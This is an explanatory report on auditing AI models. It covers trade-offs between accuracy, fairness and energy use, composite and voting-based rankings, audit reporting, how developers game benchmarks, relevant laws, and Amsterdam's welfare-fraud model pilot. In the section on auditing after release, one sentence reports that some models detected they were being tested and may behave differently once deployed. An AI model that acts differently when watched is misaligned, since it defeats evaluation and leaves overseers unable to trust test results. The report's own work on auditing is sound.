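| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.7% | 0.022 | Yes | 0.590 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.9% | 0.022 | Yes | 0.382 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, tuned | 62.2% | 0.036 | Yes | 0.459 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 0.038 | Yes | 0.394 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6% | 0.040 | No | 0.425 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 76.9% | 0.064 | Yes | 0.678 |
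| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 81.0% | 0.089 | Yes | 1.000 |

Llama-3.1-8B dominates Qwen3-4B, but only by 1 point of accuracy and 0.002 kWh. The reported error for each accuracy figure is about 3 points, which describes a typical single test. The average of all nine tests probably has a smaller error, nearer 1 point if the tests are independent. Even with that smaller error, the difference in accuracy between the two models has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The energy figures have no reported error, and the software estimated part of them from processor load and installed memory.

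The dominance also depends on how the tests are weighted. Six of the nine tests are medical parts of the MMLU collection, so MMLU has two thirds of the weight in the overall accuracy. Qwen3-4B did slightly better than Llama-3.1-8B on each of the other three. If MMLU counted as one test out of four, Qwen3-4B would lead by 66.3% to 66.1% and join the front.

Auditors can guard against this by dropping a model only when another beats it by more than the measurement error. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) instead builds its front from a low estimate of each model's quality and a high estimate of its cost. It notes that this makes poor recommendations less likely but does not guarantee anything. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) drops a model only if another is better on every metric, because someone who cares only about a metric on which two models tie has no reason, on performance grounds,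 to discard either.

The front can also include too many models. Qwen3-0.6B is on it because it used about 1% less energy than Llama-3.2-3B, which was 12 points more accurate. Adding dimensions makes this worse, since a model needs only one small advantage to stay on the front. If ten models' scores were unrelated across dimensions, about three models would be on the front with two dimensions and about eight with five.

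A weighted sum of accuracy and energy can't select every model on the front. Moving from Llama-3.2-3B to the tuned Qwen3-1.7B uses 0.014 kWh more and gains 1.4 points. Moving from there to Llama-3.1-8B uses only another 0.002 kWh and gains a further 7.4 points, so any weights that favour the first move also favour the second. No set of weights therefore selects Qwen3-1.7B, but choosing the most accurate model within a limit of 0.037 kWh does. Two others among the nine can also be selected by an energy limit but not by weights.

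Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, found many more such cases in published fronts, using logarithmic scales for error and resources. A median of 62.5% of the models on each front could never be the best choice, however error and resources were weighted. Ignatov also applied eight common selection rules to 96 fronts, and they picked a median of five different models per front. Changing a unit, such as from seconds to milliseconds, altered the choice made by one rule in current use on 94 of the 96 fronts.

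### Distance from an ideal model

Sudhi and colleagues object that a Pareto front offers no way to compare the models that miss it. They prefer a rating that Mehditabar, Rajput and colleagues (2025), in *Smart but Costly?*, developed for coding models. It rescales accuracy and energy efficiency so that the worst model in the set gets 0 and the best gets 1, then measures how far each model is from a perfect score on both:

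distance = √[(1 − accuracy)² + (1 − efficiency)²]

A model's rating, from 1 to 5, depends on which of five rings around the ideal it falls in. Mehditabar and colleagues chose distance from the ideal because an ordinary average gives too high a score to a model that is excellent on one measure and terrible on the other, while a harmonic mean gives it too low a score.

This rating classes both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B as "strong", which seems fairer than the front's result, since the two models are almost indistinguishable. But the rating also weights the measures implicitly. Its scaling treats the range of accuracy across the candidates, 56.1 points, as equal to the range of energy use, 0.077 kWh, so losing about 7 points of accuracy counts as much as using an extra 0.01 kWh.

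As a result, the tuned Qwen3-14B, the most accurate model at 81.0%, is rated "weak". It used the most energy, so its distance would be at least 1 however accurate it was. Llama-3.2-3B has the best distance, although its accuracy was only about 61%. Few hospitals would accept the lower accuracy to save 0.067 kWh over several thousand questions. Sudhi and colleagues acknowledge that priorities differ and tried other weights and scales. The best group stayed fairly stable, so the rating may be good enough for a shortlist.

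### Two formulas for a composite score

Hesse and colleagues ranked their 326 image classifiers with a score called QUBA, which measures how far each model is from an average one:

QUBA = Σ *wᵢ* × (*sᵢ* − *μᵢ*)/*σᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the model's result on quality *i*, *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are the average and standard deviation across models, and *wᵢ* is the weight. The sign is reversed for calibration error and size, where lower is better. The three kinds of robustness get a weight of 1/3 each, so together they count as much as accuracy. Object focus and shape bias get 1/2 each, and the other four qualities get 1.

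EVA02-B/14 has the highest score, 1.08, followed by Hiera-B-Plus with 1.03. Because the weights add up to 6, the lead of 0.05 equals 0.30 standard deviations on a single quality with a weight of 1. Doubling the weight of class balance (even performance across types of image) would therefore put Hiera-B-Plus ahead of EVA02-B/14 if it were more than 0.30 standard deviations better on that quality. Hiera-B-Plus has a class balance of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for EVA02-B/14. Hesse and colleagues found that the Hiera models took the top places under that weighting.

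Dynascore, which Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, created for language models, converts every metric into points of performance:

Dynascore = Σ *w* × *M*/*r*

*M* is the model's result on a metric, and *r* is that metric's exchange rate, the amount of that metric worth one point of performance. To estimate *r*, Ma and colleagues sort the models by performance. They divide the difference in *M* between each pair of adjacent models by the difference in performance, then average the absolute values.

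Suppose three models have accuracies of 80%, 78% and 70%, and leave 6, 10 and 14 gigabytes of memory free. The first and second models differ by 4 gigabytes and 2 points, or 2 gigabytes per point. The second and third differ by 4 gigabytes and 8 points, or 0.5 gigabytes per point. The average of the two rates is 1.25 gigabytes per point. With half the weight on each metric, the first model scores 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 6/1.25 = 42.4, the second 43.0 and the third 40.6.

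Performance gets half the weight by default because a useless program that always gives the same answer can do very well on every other measure. It is fast and small, and it scores 100 for fairness and robustness because changing a name or a spelling never changes its output. Even with this weighting, such a program got a slightly higher overall score than a real model, FastText, when the task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative (57.94 against 57.39), although FastText performed far better on the task itself (53.32 against 35.93).

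When users put more weight on speed and memory, FastText rises from last to third among seven models. Santhanam and colleagues found that changing the weights could also change which model ranked first. With Dynascore's default weights, ColBERTv2-M scored 19.127 on one search test, just ahead of ColBERTv2-S at 19.118, although it cost $10.09 per million searches and ColBERTv2-S cost $8.19. ColBERTv2-S ranked first when accuracy and cost were weighted at 40% each and response time at 20%.

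### A composite score taken apart

*RAISE* (Nguyen and Do, 2025) averages four dimensions into a "Responsibility Score" for three kinds of neural network: a plain one (MLP), a deeper one (TabResNet) and a Transformer. The three models predicted about equally well on one of the paper's datasets, German Credit, a small set of loan records.

| | MLP | TabResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.556 |
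| Fairness | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.940 |
| Robustness | 0.914 | 0.613 | 0.817 |
| Sustainability | 0.986 | 0.969 | 0.248 |
| **Published total** | **0.835** | **0.746** | **0.640** |
| Total with emissions as the only sustainability metric | 0.838 | 0.751 | 0.821 |
| The same, without loss sensitivity | 0.853 | 0.828 | 0.856 |
| Emissions only, scaled within German Credit | 0.801 | 0.652 | 0.578 |

The Transformer comes last because of its sustainability score, which is the average of four metrics. The model scored 0.020 for its number of parameters, 0 on each of two counts of arithmetic operations, and 0.972 for emissions. The two operation counts measure nearly the same thing, so one property makes up half the score. If the sustainability score is based on emissions alone, the Transformer moves from last to second.

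Loss sensitivity, a robustness metric that measures how much a model's error changes when the input changes slightly, matters almost as much. TabResNet scored 0 on it. In the only robustness test that attacked the models directly, the Transformer lost 1 point of accuracy, TabResNet lost 4 and the MLP lost 5. Also dropping loss sensitivity puts the Transformer first, by 0.003.

But the Transformer's emissions score of 0.972 is high because Nguyen and Do scaled emissions against the highest figure for any model on any dataset, which was the Transformer's own figure on the much larger Diabetes dataset. On German Credit, it still emitted about 6.6 times as much as the MLP. If the scale covers German Credit alone, the Transformer's emissions score is 0 and it ranks last again. Both scales are defensible, but a lender would learn more from the emissions in grams.

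The MLP's fairness score of 0.900 is also an average, and it doesn't show the 33-point gap between men's and women's false positive rates. The Transformer's gap was 6 points. Neither gap estimate is reliable, because each test split has only about 60 women. If 20 of them are actual negatives, one changed prediction moves the women's rate by 5 points.

Nguyen and Do recommend the four separate scores over the total. These recalculations support that advice, because the Transformer can rank first, second or last depending on reasonable choices about what to count and how to scale it.

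### When a new candidate changes the order

In the Dynascore example, the model with 78% accuracy won, but adding a fourth model with 79.9% accuracy and 5 gigabytes of free memory makes the 80% model win instead. The 80% model dominates the new one, so adding it should not change the winner. However, the two are so close in accuracy that their exchange rate is 10 gigabytes per point, which raises the average rate from 1.25 to about 4.4. Each free gigabyte then adds much less to a model's score, and the 80% model scores 40.7 to the former winner's 40.1.

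Decision theorists call this rank reversal, and it also affects the distance rating in the medical study. Four of the 26 candidates are versions of two very small Gemma models. All four are dominated and have accuracies of 30% or less. Without them, the accuracy scale starts at 40.7% instead of 24.9%, so each percentage point of accuracy has more effect on the rating. Llama-3.2-3B's distance rises from 0.382 to 0.517 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.394 to 0.440, which makes Llama-3.1-8B the winner. A vendor could exploit this by entering a few poor models that stretch the scale in its favour.

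Not everyone regards rank reversal as a fault. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) cites Saaty and Vargas's view that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. That may be true if the new option provides new information, such as how little energy a good model needs, but a bad Gemma model seems to provide none about two Llama models.

Cabral, Giarda and colleagues checked 27 cases based on published decision methods in *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025). In 96.3% of them, the top choice stayed the same when the researchers made the losing options slightly worse. But in 48.1%, comparing the options two at a time and rebuilding the ranking from the results gave a different order. So the winner seems more dependable than the full ranking, at least under small changes.

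The usual remedy is to fix the scales before seeing the candidates. *PEJWAK* (2026), which proposes its own scoring method, added an option that was worse than all the others on every criterion, and three pairs of options swapped places. Fixed scales prevent such swaps. QUBA fixes its scales by keeping the averages and standard deviations from its 326 models. When Hesse and colleagues recalculated them from random samples of 100 models, the rankings hardly changed (an average correlation of 0.97).

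### Metrics as voters

Another way to avoid scaling is to use only the order of the models on each metric, as if each metric were a voter. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to this idea. They give an example from HELM's results on formal logic questions:

| | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
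| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Each model loses to one of the others on two metrics, so majority rule doesn't produce a winner.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids circles but brings back rank reversal. On world history questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, which was less accurate than every other model. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead overall. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

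Arrow's theorem, proved by the economist Kenneth Arrow, shows that no cleverer voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. With three or more models and at least two metrics, no rule based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent order for any combination of rankings.
- It puts one model above another if every metric does.
- It compares two models without regard to any others.
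- It doesn't simply follow one metric.

The theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but the rankings that real metrics produce are more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues show that a majority vote works if, for example, the models can be ordered, perhaps by size, so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Across the sets of models and metrics they tried, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it did so 80.84% of the time.

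If there is no consistent ranking, one option is to look for a model that beats every other one. If there is none, the shortlist is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from the OpenML collection, 40 gave a full ranking, another 21 had a model that beat every other, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist that excluded some models.

Voting doesn't remove the need for weights. Each metric gets one vote, so someone who includes three slightly different accuracy metrics and one fairness metric has given accuracy three times the weight of fairness. RAISE's two operation counts create the same problem. Votes also don't reflect the size of a difference, so a 1% saving in energy can cancel out a 12-point advantage in accuracy.

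### The case for a composite score

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a composite score with fixed scales, because such a score uses the size of the differences between models and not just their order. Somebody then has to state how much energy a point of accuracy is worth, which rankings leave out.

The clinic must install one model, and methods other than a weighted score may leave several. Santhanam and colleagues point out that, of the methods they consider, only a weighted score gives a complete ranking, and that it can be applied after models that miss minimum requirements have been removed. Ranking by accuracy alone is in effect a weighted score with a weight of zero on everything else, and Ma and colleagues argue that it doesn't match what most users want. Publishing the weights also lets a patient group object to them, which is harder to do when a committee reads a table of results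 and makes a private judgement.

The weights are easiest to dispute when the trade-offs are stated in real units. The clinic drops M because it misses the fairness threshold and N because L dominates it, which leaves K and L. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are ill, K finds 176 of the ill patients and L finds 168. K uses 50 watt-hours more electricity, which costs about one cent at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. K's gap between women and men is one point wider than L's, but still within the limit.

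K is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks finding an ill patient is worth more than about 6 watt-hours, unless the one-point difference in fairness matters a great deal to them. L got a higher equal-weight score because the scaling made the 50 watt-hours between the most and least efficient models count as much as the 8 points between the highest and lowest shares of ill patients flagged. Those 8 points represent 16 patients, and clinics would be unlikely to accept that trade-off if it were stated explicitly.

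## Reporting the audit and having it checked by outsiders

If the clinic installs Model K, patients and regulators who weren't present at the tests will have to judge that decision from the audit report. To check it, they need:

- the exact version of the system that the auditors tested
- the source of the test data, and any cases left out
- the size of each group, and its number of real positives
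- each metric's formula, result and confidence interval
- every test that the model failed or that gave no clear answer
- the hardware and measurement boundary behind each energy figure
- the pass marks, who set them and when

An entry for one metric might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Gap between women and men in the share of ill patients flagged |
|---|---|
| System | Model K, version 2.1, 16-bit, threshold 0.30, with the fingerprint of its file |
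| Data | All patients with a confirmed diagnosis at the clinic in 2025 |
| Men | 2,238 of 2,500 ill patients flagged (89.5%) |
| Women | 2,163 of 2,500 ill patients flagged (86.5%) |
| Sex not recorded | 53 of 60 ill patients flagged, left out of the gap |
| Result | 3.0 points, 95% interval 1.2 to 4.8 |
| Pass mark | Whole interval at or below 5 points, set by the medical director before testing |
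| Verdict | Pass |
| No clear answer | Women over 75: 33 of 41 flagged, interval 66% to 90% |

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the model's file. Changing even one weight gives a different string, so anyone who has the file can confirm that it is the version the auditors tested.

The row for patients whose sex is missing matters because those 60 people could change the verdict. If all of them were women and the model had missed every one, the gap would be just over 5 points. The auditors also recorded that the model flagged 53 of the 60, so a reader can rule this out. The largest gap still possible is 3.5 points, which would occur if the seven missed patients were all women and the 53 flagged were all men.

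### Model cards and transparency indexes

Developers usually publish much shorter documents. A model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Fact sheets, which IBM researchers proposed around the same time, do the same for a whole AI service. Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* that such documents have no standard form, don't cover everything that European law requires and aren't adapted to particular sectors.

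Many cards are also incomplete. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, though an auditor would want those three most.

Companies that build large models disclose little too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 disclosure indicators, including the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of the final training run. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

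Some of that fall comes from changes to the index, which added indicators and companies in 2025. But some companies also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had used 570,000 to 760,000 kWh for training, but it disclosed no such figure in 2025.

The index measures only openness, so a company gets the same credit for disclosing high energy use as low energy use. None of its 100 indicators is specifically about fairness between groups, which would come under general questions about risk.

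Model providers may now be giving more of the information to governments and business partners instead of the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes uneven progress among 13 providers and warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure.

### Who does the checking

US bank regulators have a useful standard for reviewers called "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says reviewers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence to get it changed.

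A developer's own staff usually have the expertise and full access to the model, but they have a stake in whether it passes the audit. Many self-assessments are questionnaires. Teixeira and colleagues describe one that scores a project's risk across 15 categories, and a Canadian government version with six risk areas and two mitigation areas. Such questionnaires can reveal that nobody has thought about a problem, but a team's answers cannot replace test results.

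Hired auditors can get similar access by contract, but the client chooses and pays them. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, has made some of their work public. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of these audits, conducted by 11 auditors. One auditor graded tools as "passed" on various standards, even where data on race or sex was missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed anything.

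Independent researchers choose their own questions and can publish bad results, but they rarely see inside the model. In *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes AI audits as probing a system "without direct access to the internals". Such audits can still be powerful. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in the hospital software because they had a hospital's records, which were more useful for this than its code would have been.

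Using all three kinds of auditor makes sense for a high-stakes system. Staff can run the full set of tests, a hired auditor can repeat a sample of them with the same access, and outside researchers can test the released product. The hired auditor will be more independent if someone other than the developer, such as the clinic, appoints them.

### What access each dimension requires

| | What auditors can test from outputs alone | What needs more access |
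|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Whether changing a name changes the decision | Error rates, which need true outcomes and group membership; calibration, which needs probabilities |
| Robustness | Damaged inputs, rewordings and repeated runs | The strongest attacks, which need the weights |
| Interpretability | Whether changing the factor a model cites changes its answer | Tests that randomise the weights or examine internal activity |
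| Efficiency | Response time and price | Memory use, and throughput on a fully loaded machine |
| Energy use and emissions | Almost nothing | Hardware readings, the boundary and the local grid's carbon intensity |

When auditors have limited access to a model, calibration is often the first measurement they have to drop, as happened with HELM Lite. They can prompt a language model for its confidence, but the number it writes may differ from the probability it calculates internally.

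The problem is worse for energy. A customer of a hosted model can time each reply and count its tokens, but can't see how many other requests the processor was handling at once. Larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five in the measurements described earlier, so an outsider's estimate could be wrong by that much even if everything else in it were right.

A company that won't hand over its weights can let auditors work on its premises, or run their test program itself and give them the complete logs. The auditors then need to check that the company tested the product it sells. They can send some of the same cases through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers, repeating each case if the model's answers vary. Companies sometimes serve customers a quantized version, and Wan and colleagues' index includes an indicator for whether they disclose this.

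### How developers can game the results

The easiest way to game an audit is to run many tests and report only the ones the model passes. If a model has a 30% chance of passing each of five unrelated fairness tests, it has an 83% chance of passing at least one. Gerchick and colleagues use the term "discrimination-hacking" for choosing data or models that make the metrics look better. They also found that some audits in New York used invented applicants with scores from a random number generator, and others used test data that gave every group the same selection rate, so these audits don't show how a tool treats real people.

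Setting the metrics and pass marks in advance prevents much of this, as long as the report includes every planned test. The auditor should also choose the data. Old reports need to stay online, because some New York employers or auditors replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

A developer can also train a model on the test. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, did this deliberately with six small models, none larger than 220 million parameters. In one experiment, they trained each model on the public questions and answers of nine HELM Lite tests and left out the tenth. These are some of the results for a model with 69 million parameters:

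| | Best model on the leaderboard, May 2025 | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| Law (LegalBench) | 75.7% | 99.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA), left out of training | 97.2% | 0.0% |

The small model beat the leading model on all nine tests it had trained on. On the test it hadn't seen, it scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers, so it apparently wasn't choosing from them.

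A few new questions can easily expose cheating this crude. Cheating is much harder to detect in a capable model that saw part of a test during training, because the model would also do fairly well on new questions and its inflated score would look plausible. Outsiders have little information to help them detect this, since Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests. Hasan and colleagues didn't try to cheat on HELM's fairness or calibration metrics, but they think those are vulnerable too.

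They recommend adding private or regularly changing tests to the public ones. Outsiders can't check whether private questions and answers are any good, but testers can partly solve this by publishing questions once they have replaced them. The clinic has an easier task because its patients' records were never public, though it still has to make sure that the vendor didn't train on them.

A vendor can also be selective with explanations, by choosing the method that makes the model look best or by showing three tidy examples out of thousands of cases. Auditors who produce the explanations themselves should therefore fix the method and its settings beforehand and draw the cases at random.

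A company can report energy use for a fully loaded server or leave out cooling, so figures like those compared earlier should be reported with the server load and what the measurement includes. Auditors should measure energy use under the workload the buyer expects.

### What the law requires as of December 2026

No law or official guidance discussed here requires a joint audit of all five dimensions. The UK's roadmap for AI assurance isn't in the table because it is a policy paper about the market for such checks, not a set of tests for models.

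| | New York's Local Law 144 | EU AI Act | US bank guidance, SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Data checks for bias in high-risk systems | None |
| Robustness | None | Required for high-risk systems | Partly, through tests on later data |
| Interpretability | None | Users of high-risk systems must be able to interpret outputs | Suggested as one way to check a model's design |
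| Efficiency | None | No general limit | None |
| Energy use and emissions | None | Energy records for general-purpose models | None |
| Status | In force | High-risk rules start in December 2027 | Not binding |

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers must have an independent auditor examine a hiring or promotion tool every year. They must also publish each group's selection rate and the ratio of that rate to the highest group's rate. Auditors can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and they may not guess applicants' race or sex. The law doesn't require employers to do anything about a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

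The audit also doesn't have to show that the tool finds good candidates, so a tool that picked people at random would do very well. For tools that give scores, the law bases the published ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cutoff. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 from each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the top 100 and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

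Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although nearly all of these companies use software to track applicants. The rest aren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In an earlier study, Lucas Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

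The audits that do exist are often incomplete. The researchers couldn't find the date of the tool's first use in 86% of them, although the law requires it, and 83% reported that some applicants' race or sex was missing. In 53%, at least one group's ratio was below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. If the applicants with missing data all belonged to one group and the tool rejected them all, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Dividing those applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants lowers this to 28%, which is probably closer to the truth.

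Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by New York State's Comptroller of the law's first two years. The city had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the DCWP. The DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and counts algorithmic decisions among its priorities.

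The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness. These systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and their providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Providers must also use sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias. The Act doesn't set an acceptable error rate or gap between groups. Technical standards are meant to supply much of the missing detail, but they are late.

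This delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A European lender therefore has another year before the Act requires its credit model to meet these standards.

The same regulation makes fairness audits easier by letting more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as records of ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Auditors with these records don't have to guess ethnicity from names. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such data for this purpose when strictly necessary. The new rules extend this exception, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

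The Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to record their models' known or estimated energy consumption. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Regulators can ask for the records, but developers don't have to publish them, so a buyer comparing two models may never see the figures.

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that advises borrowers.

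The guidance is strongest on checking whether a model works. Banks should examine its design, compare its predictions with actual outcomes and keep monitoring it, even if a vendor refuses to share the code. But the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and doesn't mention energy use or fairness between groups. A model that wrongly refuses creditworthy minority applicants would count as a risk only to the extent that it harmed the bank's finances. Separate anti-discrimination laws protect the applicants.

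The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in 2025 by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology under the previous government, counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market. It says the market was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024 and could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are removed. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market. More auditors would help only if they also had the access needed to audit each dimension, and revenue growth is not evidence that their audits are good.

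## Repeating the audit after release

An audit's results apply to one frozen system, tested on cases from one period. They start to go out of date once the clinic installs Model K. The mix of patients changes, the laboratory replaces an analyser, or the vendor sends an update. With a language model, somebody may edit the prompt. New hardware can change the time and electricity used for each patient, and occasionally a prediction. Users also adapt. Doctors who find the model usually right may stop checking it, and loan applicants learn which answers get approved.

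*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on 87 papers and three workshops, adds that most tests before release take place in controlled settings, which can't reproduce the variety of real use. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently after release.

### What Amsterdam tested before its pilot

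In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications to investigate for possible mistakes. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and in more than half of cases they found nothing wrong. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a problem in a higher share of them.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the project with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, publishing their findings in June 2025. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

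Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the readable type of model described earlier. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly. These are the original model's results by nationality:

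| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants in the last row and against non-Dutch applicants in the other three. The city's measure, in the second row, also understates the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants with nothing to find. Among these applicants, non-Dutch people were 70% more likely to be flagged, but the second row shows a difference of only 29% because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to find. Even if the city had brought both groups to 14% on its own measure, the rates in the third row would still have been about 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch applicants.

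In a trial without consequences, Amsterdam ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from *MIT Technology Review*. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

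The developers then reweighted the training data, much as in the earlier bank example. Among applications that deserved investigation, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western ones more, and did the reverse among the rest. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown, and so had the disadvantage for full-time parents, a group the city hadn't checked.

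In March 2022, the Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, called for an end to the project. They argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city dropped age and some other inputs but continued the project.

### What happened in the pilot

The city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications between April and August 2023 (accounts differ on the exact months). Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones, reversing both earlier biases. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children fared worse. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the share that found a problem barely changed.

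Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data in which over half the cases were positive. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags, but the journalists found the reversed bias harder to explain. The correction may have overshot because the new applicants differed from the old ones.

Chance is another possibility. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, a gap at least as large as the one between them would occur only about one time in 30.

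The city's account is more favourable. Its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared better than the old method, with fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings. If 100 investigations find 45 problems and 140 find 63, the number of people investigated without a problem being found rises from 55 to 77. Lighthouse Reports published its code and the counts behind its analysis, so outsiders can check the analysis. But it depends on totals supplied by the city, which couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

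### Why the city stopped

The alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had told it to stop, arguing that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was needed. Fixing one bias also wouldn't protect people who belonged to several groups, such as migrant women. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, agrees that the model had such problems but points out that the city went back to caseworkers, who have them too.

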